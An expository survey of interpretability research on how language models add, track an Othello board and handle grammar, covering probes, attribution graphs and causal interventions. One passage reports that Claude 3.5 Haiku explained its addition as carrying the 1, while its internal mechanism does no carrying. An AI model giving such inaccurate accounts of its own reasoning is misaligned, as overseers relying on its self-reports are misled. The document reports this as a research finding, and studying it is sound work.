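In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released by the AI company Anthropic in October 2024. Single units in a language model tend to take part in many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute model in which 30 million "features" replace the original units. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers' main tool, the attribution graph, shows which features influenced which others, and how strongly, in producing the answer to a given prompt. They then pruned the graph, labelled the features by looking at what activates them, and grouped similar ones together.

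The graph thus describes the substitute, and does so incompletely. It contains error terms wherever the substitute fails to match Haiku, and it takes Haiku's attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing the matching activations in Haiku itself.

For 36 + 59, the graph splits into parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features that respond to numbers near 36 and to numbers near 59 or 60 feed a feature for adding such numbers, which feeds a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for exactly that combination, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table and feeds a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The paths meet near the end and together give 95, the number ending in 5 that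 is closest to 92.

The network needs both paths to get the exact sum. Combined with the last digit, a rough estimate that is off by less than five is enough to identify the sum, because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. The digit path doesn't have to carry, because the rough path supplies the tens.

Interventions mostly supported this. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98. The answer stayed in the nineties, but its last digit changed, apparently to that of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, although the same reasoning with 6 + 6 would give 92. The paths therefore seem to be separate, but it is not fully clear exactly what happens when one of them breaks.

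Lindsey and colleagues also found the table entry for 6 and 9 active in text without written sums. For example, this feature was active in a list of academic references, at the point where Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When they swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does part of the addition, because memorizing the string "36+59=95" would not help in a bibliography.

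Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But the graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, and the mechanism they make up involves no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arose because Haiku learned to explain addition and to do it separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, and it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right, so the two need not agree. The method Haiku described gives the right answer to every sum, but it is not how the network adds.

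### Where the accounts conflict

The helix and the heuristics are competing explanations of how GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B add, but much of the evidence fits both. For example, suppose a hidden unit is active whenever the sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would class it as a heuristic about the last digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe its input as a wave of period 10 in a + b. Under both explanations, silencing the unit would make the model less accurate on sums that end in 5. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such waves and regard them as part of a larger collection of rules.

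The helix and heuristics accounts differ on what happens between the two numbers and the answer. On the helix account, GPT-J represents the sum in a compact form around layer 18, and later layers use it. On the heuristics account, many units each make their own set of answers more likely, and the sum need not be represented anywhere until their effects are combined. Kantamneni and Tegmark have some evidence for the compact form. At some layers, a helix for a + b with nine parameters fitted the activations at the final position better than 27 theory-free directions did. The evidence is weaker for Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less effect on the answer. A sharper test would be to overwrite only that helix with the one for a different sum. If later units use the helix, their rules should all switch together to the new sum, whereas many should stay the same if each unit works separately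 from the original two numbers.

The Haiku account is about a different model, so it can't directly contradict the other two. Its features for approximate size and last digits look like the rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe. They also divide a number much as the helix does, into a position on a line and a position on a dial of ten. The Haiku account adds the order of the steps, with table entries coming between the inputs and the properties of the sum.

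None of the three comes close to what Nanda and colleagues achieved for their one-layer network, where formulas could replace most of the hidden units with almost no loss of performance. The language-model studies can't be ranked by the percentages they report, because these measure different things. The 96 per cent for the arithmetic circuit concerns which parts matter and is compatible with any account of what they do. The 75 per cent for the fitted waves is a better guide to how much the helix explains, but it leaves a quarter of the performance unexplained even among the units the researchers had selected as important. Haiku has no comparable figure for addition. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and say that even their successes capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing.

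All of these studies also looked at models that read a number such as 36 as a single symbol, or at sums small enough for that to be possible. Some models, such as Gemma-2-9B, read one digit at a time. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that such a model needs a further procedure to combine the digits, and Nikankin and colleagues note that the methods people learn for long addition rely on separate digits. A model that reads digits separately might carry the 1, as people do.

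## How a network trained on Othello moves keeps track of the board

Researchers could search a network trained to add for methods that people already knew. They have fewer known methods to look for in a transformer trained on the board game Othello. The game's rules determine which moves are legal, but a transformer can't apply them as a person would, by updating the board after each move.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can change discs several squares away, and a disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

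Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move from a list of the moves so far. The network received only the names of the squares played, as 60 arbitrary symbols, with no information that the squares form a grid or that discs change colour. It was trained on 20 million games in which a program chose each move at random from the legal ones, so it could learn which moves are legal but not which are good. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training.

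To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another one without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

### Black, white and empty

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the board from the network's activations, labelling every square black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, got 20.4 per cent of squares wrong in the best layer, not much better than the 26.7 per cent for a linear probe on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, which has its own hidden layer, got only 1.7 per cent wrong.

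A nonlinear probe may work out some of the board itself, but the trained network must do most of the computation. When the probe was applied to an untrained network, whose activations also preserve some information about the moves, it still got at least 25.4 per cent of squares wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

The researchers tested whether the network uses this representation by changing it. They picked one square and adjusted the network's activations, step by step and over several layers, until the probe's output showed a different disc there. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each wrongly included or omitted move as an error. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention.

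The researchers repeated the experiment with boards that no legal game could produce, and the network averaged only 0.06 errors. We would not expect a network that relied on correlations between moves to predict the right moves for these boards, because no sequence of moves leads to them. The result also meets the requirement that a representation must be capable of being wrong. After the intervention, the network misrepresents the actual board, and it makes the mistakes we would expect from that misrepresentation.

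### Mine and yours

Neel Nanda, who had also led the analysis of the one-layer adding network, thought the methods in this study were suspiciously powerful. He expected networks to store features as directions in the space of activations, which a linear probe can find. Because the linear probe had failed, either this expectation was wrong or the network stored something simpler than colour, from which the nonlinear probe computed the colour.

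In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes finding the answer by looking at hidden units that were active on every other move. One of them responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on one player's turn, and to the opposite colours on the other's. This makes sense if the unit responds to whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than to its colour.

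The first two moves of a game show how the two ways of labelling differ. Li and colleagues name squares by a letter for the row and a number for the column. D4 and E5 start out black, and D5 and E4 start out white. Black plays C5, which traps D5 and turns it black. White replies with E6, which traps E5 and turns it white. If "mine" means belonging to the player about to move, the labels are:

| Square | After black plays C5 (white to move) | After white plays E6 (black to move) |
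|---|---|---|
| C5 | black, yours | black, mine |
| D4 | black, yours | black, mine |
| E4 | white, mine | white, yours |
| E5 | black, yours | white, yours |

The disc on C5 stays black but goes from "yours" to "mine" because it is now Black's turn. The disc on E5 changes colour but remains "yours".

A linear probe can't convert "mine" and "yours" labels into "black" and "white" ones. Suppose the network stores m = 1 for a disc that is mine and m = −1 for one that is yours, and t = 1 if black is to move and t = −1 if white is. A disc is black exactly when m and t are equal. A linear probe computes a·m + b·t + c and classifies the disc as black if the result is positive. Getting both kinds of black disc right requires a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. Getting both kinds of white disc right requires a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which give c < 0, so no choice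 of weights works for all four cases. A nonlinear probe can compare m with t, and Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' probe had learned to do this.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared the labels systematically. Linear probes for black, white and empty reached about 75 per cent accuracy, roughly what a probe would score if it recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6 per cent. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) measured 99.4 per cent at the layer it used.

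The new labels also made interventions simpler. To change a disc from yours to mine, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations. The predictions then averaged 0.10 errors on the altered board, about as few as with the more complicated method. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc, and the predictions averaged 0.02 errors. The researchers also found attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves, or only to the opponent's. A network would need such heads if it tracked ownership relative to the player.

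*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) likewise found that the linear encoding generally grew stronger in deeper layers, and that changing it at certain layers about halfway through the network affected the predicted moves.

Li and colleagues were right that the network represents the board and uses that representation, but their conclusion about its form depended on how they labelled the discs. They labelled them black and white, which are natural categories for a person watching the game, but the network predicts moves for both players. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same, so one set of rules for "mine" and "yours" can work for both players.

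The mismatch between the labels and the network could have gone unnoticed, because the nonlinear probe already worked well. It came to light because some researchers expected networks to store features linearly, and the linear probe's failure conflicted with that expectation. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both Othello papers, had thought that the representation was truly nonlinear.

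Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and admit that the choice of features can be partly a matter of perspective. Suppose a network that computes gravity has a unit whose value is the square of a distance. The network represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law uses the squared distance. For Othello, the evidence for "mine" and "yours" comes from the interventions and the attention heads as well as from a neater probe.

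A high probe score might partly reflect what is obvious from the moves. The list of moves shows which squares are occupied and who first played on each, so someone could guess many owners without working out which discs had changed colour. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, the score achievable from simple facts about the input. Garg revisited four well-known probing claims, including the one about the Othello board, using a floor computed from the input text alone. Some claims held up, while the text largely explained others. This doubt applies less to the Othello interventions, because they test what the network does with the board rather than how well a probe can guess it.

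### How the network works out the board

A person or an ordinary program would work out the board by starting from the opening position and applying each move in turn. A transformer with eight layers can't do that for a game of up to 60 moves. It computes the boards for all the positions in a game in parallel, layer by layer, so one board isn't finished in time to be used in computing the next.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, argues that the network instead combines many rules, each about a small part of the board. One rule applies when a player has just played A4, on the top edge, and the two squares below it, B4 and C4, are occupied. It shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards being owned by the player who has just moved. This is often right, because a move on the edge has to trap at least one disc. But the rule doesn't depend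 on who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so it sometimes applies when it shouldn't, and later layers correct the result.

The report also looked at how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each playable square. Individual hidden units in layers 4 to 6 detected three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. But silencing such units in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the relevant move by only 1.5 per cent on average. Either other parts of the network do the same job, or detecting a pattern is only a small part of how the network predicts a move.

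Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for rules. For each unit, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, to predict the unit's activation. The trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 hidden units in layer 5. When they replaced such units with their trees, the network's predictions remained accurate, but performance dropped sharply if they removed the units or fixed them at their average values.

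They then tested whether the units did what the trees described. A move to H3, for example, can be legal because of discs along a diagonal or along a row. Silencing the units for one pattern should make the move less likely when that pattern is present, but not when the move is legal for another reason. Averaged over all 60 squares, the probability of the move fell by 0.057 when the pattern was present and by 0.031 when the move was legal for another reason. The contrast was larger for near-total drops on squares away from the centre, where the move almost disappeared from the predictions in 7.7 per cent of cases with the pattern and 0.76 per cent of the others. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms that they missed. They also mention circuits, described by another researcher, that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't fit the description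 of local rules.

These results are not evidence against the network representing the board. The decision trees take the owners of the squares as inputs, and they did about as well when Singh and colleagues gave them the board as the network represents it. Simple rules would be unlikely to predict so many units from the board if the network didn't use it. The local rules are, however, evidence against the claim that the network computes the board with one compact procedure.

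Whether the network follows a procedure depends on what counts as one. In the comments on the 2024 report, one reader compared the network to a circuit that adds numbers in parallel. Each part of the circuit performs a trivial logical operation, and no part looks like an algorithm for addition. If a short description could generate all the network's rules, the rules would together amount to an algorithm that runs all at once. The report's researchers did not find such a description, but they say they can't rule out a compact algorithm alongside the rules.

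Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that it does not always work out the legal moves from a finished board. Changing the network's representation of the board in the second half of the game still changed its predictions to match, with an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the change. They suspect that the network has several circuits. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so the network may often be able to predict legal moves without using the whole board.

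### What the network extrapolates

All of these experiments concern the task the network was trained on. Someone who knows the position on an Othello board can also answer new questions about it, such as who has more discs on the edge. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks can also use what they have learned to answer new questions in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

Vafa and colleagues fine-tune a network (train it a little further) on a small set of examples of a new task, then see how it extrapolates to other inputs. In each new task, the right answer depends only on the state of the world, which in Othello is the board. If the network's representation of the world matches that state, it should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers for lists that lead to different boards. They repeat this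 with many tasks and measure both tendencies, scaling the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

Vafa and colleagues' main example comes from physics. They simulated millions of solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would be next, which it did almost perfectly. Newton's theory explains such orbits with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. They fine-tuned the network to predict this force and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search gave a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one that made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

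Researchers gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned networks on 100 examples at a time. They compared a transformer already trained to predict legal Othello moves with one that started from random weights. The trained transformer was no better at giving the same answer for the same board (it scored 0.703, and the untrained one 0.708) and was worse at giving different answers for different boards (0.624 and 0.843). In the four other network designs they tested, the same training improved the first score and lowered the second.

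Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal moves. Different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and all the networks were more likely to treat two such boards alike than two boards with different legal moves. The researchers also fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board itself. It often got some squares wrong, but its incorrect boards frequently allowed the same moves as the real ones, so it had recovered "enough of" the board to work out the next move.

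### What defenders of the board can reply

These results don't contradict the evidence from the interventions. Li and colleagues showed that a particular trained network uses a representation of the board to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues studied how a network learns something new, which they describe as a related but different question. A network could use its representation of the board for one task and solve the next in some other way, especially if it has only 100 examples to learn from.

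The random labels also make the Othello test hard. Two boards that differ by one disc get unrelated labels, so knowing what they have in common doesn't help. A network that represents the board square by square would probably give similar boards similar answers, which lowers its score for telling boards apart. Boards with the same legal moves may also tend to be similar in other ways, which could account for some of the grouping.

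Vafa and colleagues also tried more natural tasks, such as predicting whether black has more discs on the edge, and networks with better scores on the random labels learned these tasks better too. But these tasks are about black and white, and if the transformer stores each square as "mine" or "yours", it has to combine every square with whose turn it is. The tasks may therefore be harder for the transformer than they look to a person.

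The Othello test covered only the first ten moves of a game, using 210 openings that all reach the same board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks may partly memorise openings, so this may be the part of the game where networks rely least on the board. Vafa and colleagues' networks may also have been worse at predicting legal moves. Their paper gives the share of legal predictions as about 90 per cent in one place and nearly 100 per cent in another, whereas Li and colleagues' network reached 99.99 per cent.

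In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. They matched these features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without supervision. The board representation is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network, but these results don't show that any of the models would use it for something new.

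It is also unclear why a network would represent more of the board than it needs to predict the next move. One possible reason is that the rest of the board matters later in the game. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared an ordinary Othello network with a "myopic" one, whose training does not reward it for computing information useful only for later predictions. The myopic network represented the board much less well. It also trained less stably and predicted moves less accurately, so worse training in general may explain its weaker representation of the board.

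A network that fails the orbit experiment's test for Newton's laws may still have a coherent model of orbits. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test a model of the world that somebody has proposed. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them with forces, and someone who knows the ellipse can predict a planet's position without knowing any masses. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that a transformer's method depends on how much of the past it can use. With a long record of positions, it fitted an ellipse to the earlier points and continued the curve, but with a short record it computed forces from the most recent positions, as in Newton's theory.

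The two approaches could be combined. Researchers could fine-tune an Othello network to predict whether black has more discs on the edge, and then add the "mine" direction for one edge square. If the answer changed whenever this edit should change it, the network would be using its model of the board for the new task. If the answer stayed the same while the predicted moves still changed, the network would have a working model of the board but use it only to find legal moves.

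## How language models handle grammar

Researchers can check an Othello probe's answers against the board. For grammar, they use the labels linguists give to nouns, verbs, subjects and clauses. A language model is trained only to predict words, without these labels. To find out whether it learns the categories anyway, researchers first trained probes on its activations. The probes scored very well, but they could have done so by memorising individual words.

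### Probes that memorised words

Many words almost always belong to the same part of speech. A probe that can recognise a word from the activations can therefore memorise that "cabinet" is a noun and "greets" is a verb. It will score well even if the network never sorts words into nouns and verbs.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this memorising a probe can do. The real task was to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. If "the" gets 31, "keys" gets 12, "to" gets 40 and "cabinet" gets 3, the right answer for "the keys to the cabinet" is 31, 12, 40, 31, 3. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them one word at a time. They define a probe's selectivity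 as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested several probes on the first layer of the language model ELMo:

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe learned meaningless labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy on parts of speech and made memorising much harder.

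Control tasks can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe predicts parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from making individual words easier to recognise, rather than from representing parts of speech better.

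Later researchers questioned what a control score measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model, and it got 74.48 per cent of random part-of-speech labels right. Judged by selectivity, it would be the worst probe in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests ranked it best. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. That assumption looks doubtful, because each label depends only on the word, and activations usually reveal the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the activations. A probe that has to memorise the labels produces a longer code, and researchers don't have to tune the probe's size by hand.

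Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as the baseline for probes. They work best when the outcome is clear-cut. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, probes on networks that process nested brackets reached 100 per cent accuracy, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at about 24 per cent, the accuracy possible from position in the sequence alone.

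### From reading a property to changing it

Control tasks don't show whether a network uses the information a probe can extract from it. Ravichander and colleagues found that networks encode linguistic properties they don't need for their task. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a language model's activations and measured how much worse its predictions became. The size of this effect did not correlate with how accurately a probe had predicted the property beforehand.

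Because of these findings and the control tasks, researchers no longer treat a high probe score as enough evidence by itself, and now add interventions. In causal probing, they use a trained probe to alter a property in the activations, as in the Othello experiments.

This works only if the intervention changes its target property completely and leaves others alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, checked both requirements in the language model BERT. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the missing verb must agree with "boy". After changing the grammatical number (singular or plural) of "boy" in the activations, they used separately trained probes to test whether the change had worked and whether the grammatical number of "keys" had stayed the same.

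Every method tested did better on one requirement only by doing worse on the other, and none was reliable in all layers. Methods that switched a property to a different value were far more reliable than methods that deleted it. This leaves some doubt about the result of Elazar and colleagues, who used deletion. After a deletion, a prediction can stay accurate because traces of the property remain, or get worse because the deletion damaged something else. The checks also rely on probes, though not on any used in the intervention.

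### Two units that carry a number

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues worked out how one network makes the verb agree with the right noun. They studied a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries an internal state from each word to the next. Other researchers had trained it to predict the next word in Wikipedia text.

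Each of its 1,300 units has a memory cell that stores a number. When the network reads a word, it updates the cell by the rule

new value = f × old value + i × proposed value

The proposed value depends on the current word and the network's previous state. The forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1, and the network recomputes them at each word. The cell keeps its old value when f = 1 and i = 0, and replaces it with the proposed value when f = 0 and i = 1. An output gate controls how much of the stored value the rest of the network receives.

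Lakretz and colleagues silenced each unit in turn and tested the network on sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy". They counted an answer as right if the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. When the subject was plural and the intervening noun singular, silencing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 92.0 to 48.0 per cent, about the same as guessing. When the subject was singular and the noun plural, silencing unit 988 reduced accuracy from 87.2 to 54.2 per cent. No other unit had a comparable effect.

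When an idealised version of unit 776 processes "The keys to the cabinet are", the forget gate is 0 at "keys", the input gate is 1, and the proposed value is −1, so the cell stores −1. At "to", "the" and "cabinet", the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0. Even if the proposed value at "cabinet" is 0.8, the cell becomes 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0.8 = −1. Just before the verb, the output gate opens. The unit's connections to plural verbs have negative weights, and multiplying these by a negative value raises the score for "are". The real gates follow this pattern closely but not exactly.

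The gates have to close after the subject and open again after the verb, so some part of the network must track the position in the sentence. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units whose activity predicts how many grammatical phrases are still open at each word, a measure taken from brain research. One of these, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to its verb, even when another verb comes in between, and switches off immediately afterwards. Its connections push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0 more strongly than any other unit's do. Silencing the structure-tracking units as a group made the network worse at agreement across an intervening noun. The evidence for unit 1150's individual role comes from its activity and its connections.

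The network also has about ten short-range units that store whether the most recent noun is singular or plural. These are enough for "the boy greets", but after "the keys to the cabinet" they point to "is" instead of "are". When the network chose the wrong verb, the long-range units had usually stored the right number. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the short-range units sometimes outweigh the long-range ones, which would explain the network's mistakes.

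Some researchers had suggested that these networks rely on a shallow rule, such as matching the verb to the first noun. "The keys to the cabinet" can't exclude that rule, because "keys" is the first noun. A better test is a sentence with two subjects, such as "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows". A follow-up study in Italian found that the number unit stores the number of "son", resets after "says", and then stores the number of "friend".

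### A prediction about people

That follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020), first tested whether the circuit was an accident by examining 20 networks trained on Italian, each starting from different random weights. On average, silencing two units was enough to reduce accuracy to chance on sentences with a plural subject followed by a singular noun. In 19 of the networks, the most important unit had the same gate behaviour as the English number units.

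A circuit this small should have trouble tracking the grammatical number of two subjects at once. In "The boys that the farmer near the trees watches know the way", the network has to keep the number of "boys" until it reaches "know". In between, it also has to keep the number of "farmer" until it reaches "watches", which comes after "trees". The long-range units already hold the number of "boys", and the short-range units switch to the number of "trees". The network should therefore get "know" right and "watches" wrong, although "boys" is much further from its verb than "farmer" is.

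The researchers tested this with four kinds of sentence. Each had two subject–verb pairs, either one after the other or one inside the other, and the second subject was either next to its verb or separated from it by other words. The results below are for the second subject's verb in sentences where one subject was singular and the other plural.

| Sentence type | Example, in translation | Network | People |
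|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the boy loves | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| Nested, short | The son that the boy observes avoids | Many errors, but better than chance | More errors |
| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | Worse than chance | Slightly better than chance |

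On the long nested sentences, the network usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject, as the circuit predicts. If the network had only lacked information, its choices would have been random.

In the human experiment, 61 Italian-speaking psychology students each read 540 sentences, one word every half second. A third of the sentences were acceptable, a third had a verb that was wrongly singular or plural, and a third were fillers, some with other kinds of mistake. The students pressed a key when they noticed a violation, and the researchers counted how many of the wrong verbs they missed.

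If people also rely on a few specialised units, a mismatch between the subjects should cause more errors at the inner verb than at the outer one. It did, in both the long nested sentences (p = 0.008) and the short ones (p = 0.02). Based on the circuit, a mismatch should also do more harm when the inner subject is separated from its verb. People made more errors in that case, but the difference was not statistically significant. They performed slightly above chance on the long nested sentences (p = 0.028), whereas the network performed below chance.

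Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the network has no genuinely recursive procedure, one that handles a clause inside a clause by applying the same steps again. They suggest that people may differ from the network only in degree, managing two long-range dependencies at once but failing at three. Consistent with this, people find sentences with three levels of nesting almost impossible to understand. But different mechanisms can produce similar errors, and the researchers say that testing the idea will require further experiments.

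The human results matter for theories of grammar even if the brain has nothing like a number unit. One established theory says that agreement errors happen when the number of a distracting noun spreads up the sentence's grammatical tree. In the nested sentences, the distracting noun is the outer subject, which is higher in the tree than the inner verb, so its number would have to spread down. The theory also predicts fewer errors when the two nouns are further apart in the tree, but people made more errors on these inner verbs than earlier Italian studies had reported for simple phrases like "the keys to the cabinet".

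### One mechanism for questions and clefts

Agreement links a subject to its verb, while questions and relative clauses link a word to an empty position in the sentence. In "Who did the man like?", "who" is the object of "like", although it comes at the start. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty position after "like" the gap. Clefts, such as "It was the boy that the man liked", also have a filler and a gap, as does topicalisation, which moves the object to the front for emphasis ("The boy, the man liked"). Many linguistic theories hold that these constructions share an underlying structure despite their different wording.

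In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether language models process different filler-gap constructions in the same way. After "I wonder who the man liked", a model should predict the end of the sentence, because "who" is already the object of "liked". After "I wonder if the man liked", it should predict an object such as "him". The researchers copied part of the model's activation from the "who" sentence into the "if" sentence and checked whether the model now predicted a full stop.

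They didn't replace the whole activation. Their method, distributed alignment search, looks for a single direction in the space of activations that carries the difference. If b is the activation in the receiving sentence, s the activation in the other sentence and a the direction (a vector of length 1), the patched activation is

b + (s·a − b·a)a

With b = (2, 1), s = (5, 3) and a = (1, 0), this gives (5, 1), so the first number comes from s and the second from b. In a real model, the direction a usually runs across many units. The method keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts a until the patches produce the expected next word.

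In their main experiment, Boguraev and colleagues learned a direction from one or more constructions and used it to patch sentences of another. After "It was clear that the man liked", a model should predict an object. If patching with a direction learned from questions makes it predict a full stop instead, questions and clefts share at least part of a mechanism. The researchers tested seven constructions in three models of the Pythia family and reported mainly on the model with 1.4 billion weights.

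Two controls tested whether the transfer had to do with gaps. The first was subject–verb agreement, which also links distant words but leaves no gap. The second used verbs that do or don't take an object. For example, "ran" can end a sentence, while "liked" needs a word such as "him". These sentences have the same expected next words as some of the questions, but no gap. Transfer between filler–gap constructions was significantly stronger than transfer to either control at every position in one-clause sentences, and at nearly every position in two-clause ones.

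The sharing was uneven in ways the usual theories don't predict. Transfer was stronger when both fillers were animate ("who") or both inanimate ("what"), although the standard account of these constructions gives animacy no important role. Mechanisms also tended to transfer from common constructions to rare ones. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that common constructions appear often enough for a model to develop a robust mechanism for each, which it then reuses for similar rare constructions. Directions learned from one-clause sentences transferred poorly to the middle of two-clause sentences, and transfer recovered only towards the final verb.

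Boguraev and colleagues claim that these results could motivate changes to standard linguistic theory, and that studying the internals of language models can give linguists hypotheses. The evidence for a shared mechanism is stronger than the evidence for the role of frequency. The frequency trend rests on seven constructions, two of which don't fit it. Topicalisation is rare but received little from the other constructions, and restrictive relative clauses are the most common but passed little on to them. The researchers plausibly attribute both exceptions to grammatical differences from the other constructions, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the exceptions. They also note that they used only English sentences built from templates.

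### When a method is too powerful

Distributed alignment search trains its direction to make the model produce the expected word, so it raises the same worry as a large nonlinear probe. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) examined this worry by comparing seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks. They measured how far patching along each direction shifted the odds from one next word to the other, where zero means no effect.

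In the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, distributed alignment search scored 9.58 on average, compared with 3.48 for the direction from a linear probe and 0.02 for a random direction. But distributed alignment search can also make a model follow arbitrary rules for mapping inputs to outputs. Arora and colleagues therefore adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to adjust each score for success on an arbitrary rule. After this adjustment, the linear probe scored higher, at 4.08 against 2.99, as it did in every other model they tested with at least 160 million weights.

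This makes the raw size of an effect a poor measure of how well a direction captures what the model does. The problem is smaller for the transfer experiments, because a direction that merely forced a full stop after "I wonder if the man liked" should also have forced one in the control with the same next words, where transfer was weak. For claims about a single construction, the simpler direction from a linear probe may be safer.

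### What linguists can learn from a language model

Linguists who reject language models as evidence often appeal to Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of the grammar, and performance is what the speaker does with it, including slips and memory failures. On their view, a model trained on text captures only patterns of use, while linguistic theory is about the knowledge behind them. Chomsky also holds that children acquire this knowledge with the help of an innate language faculty, which restricts the grammars they consider. A network without such a faculty would then learn differently from a child.

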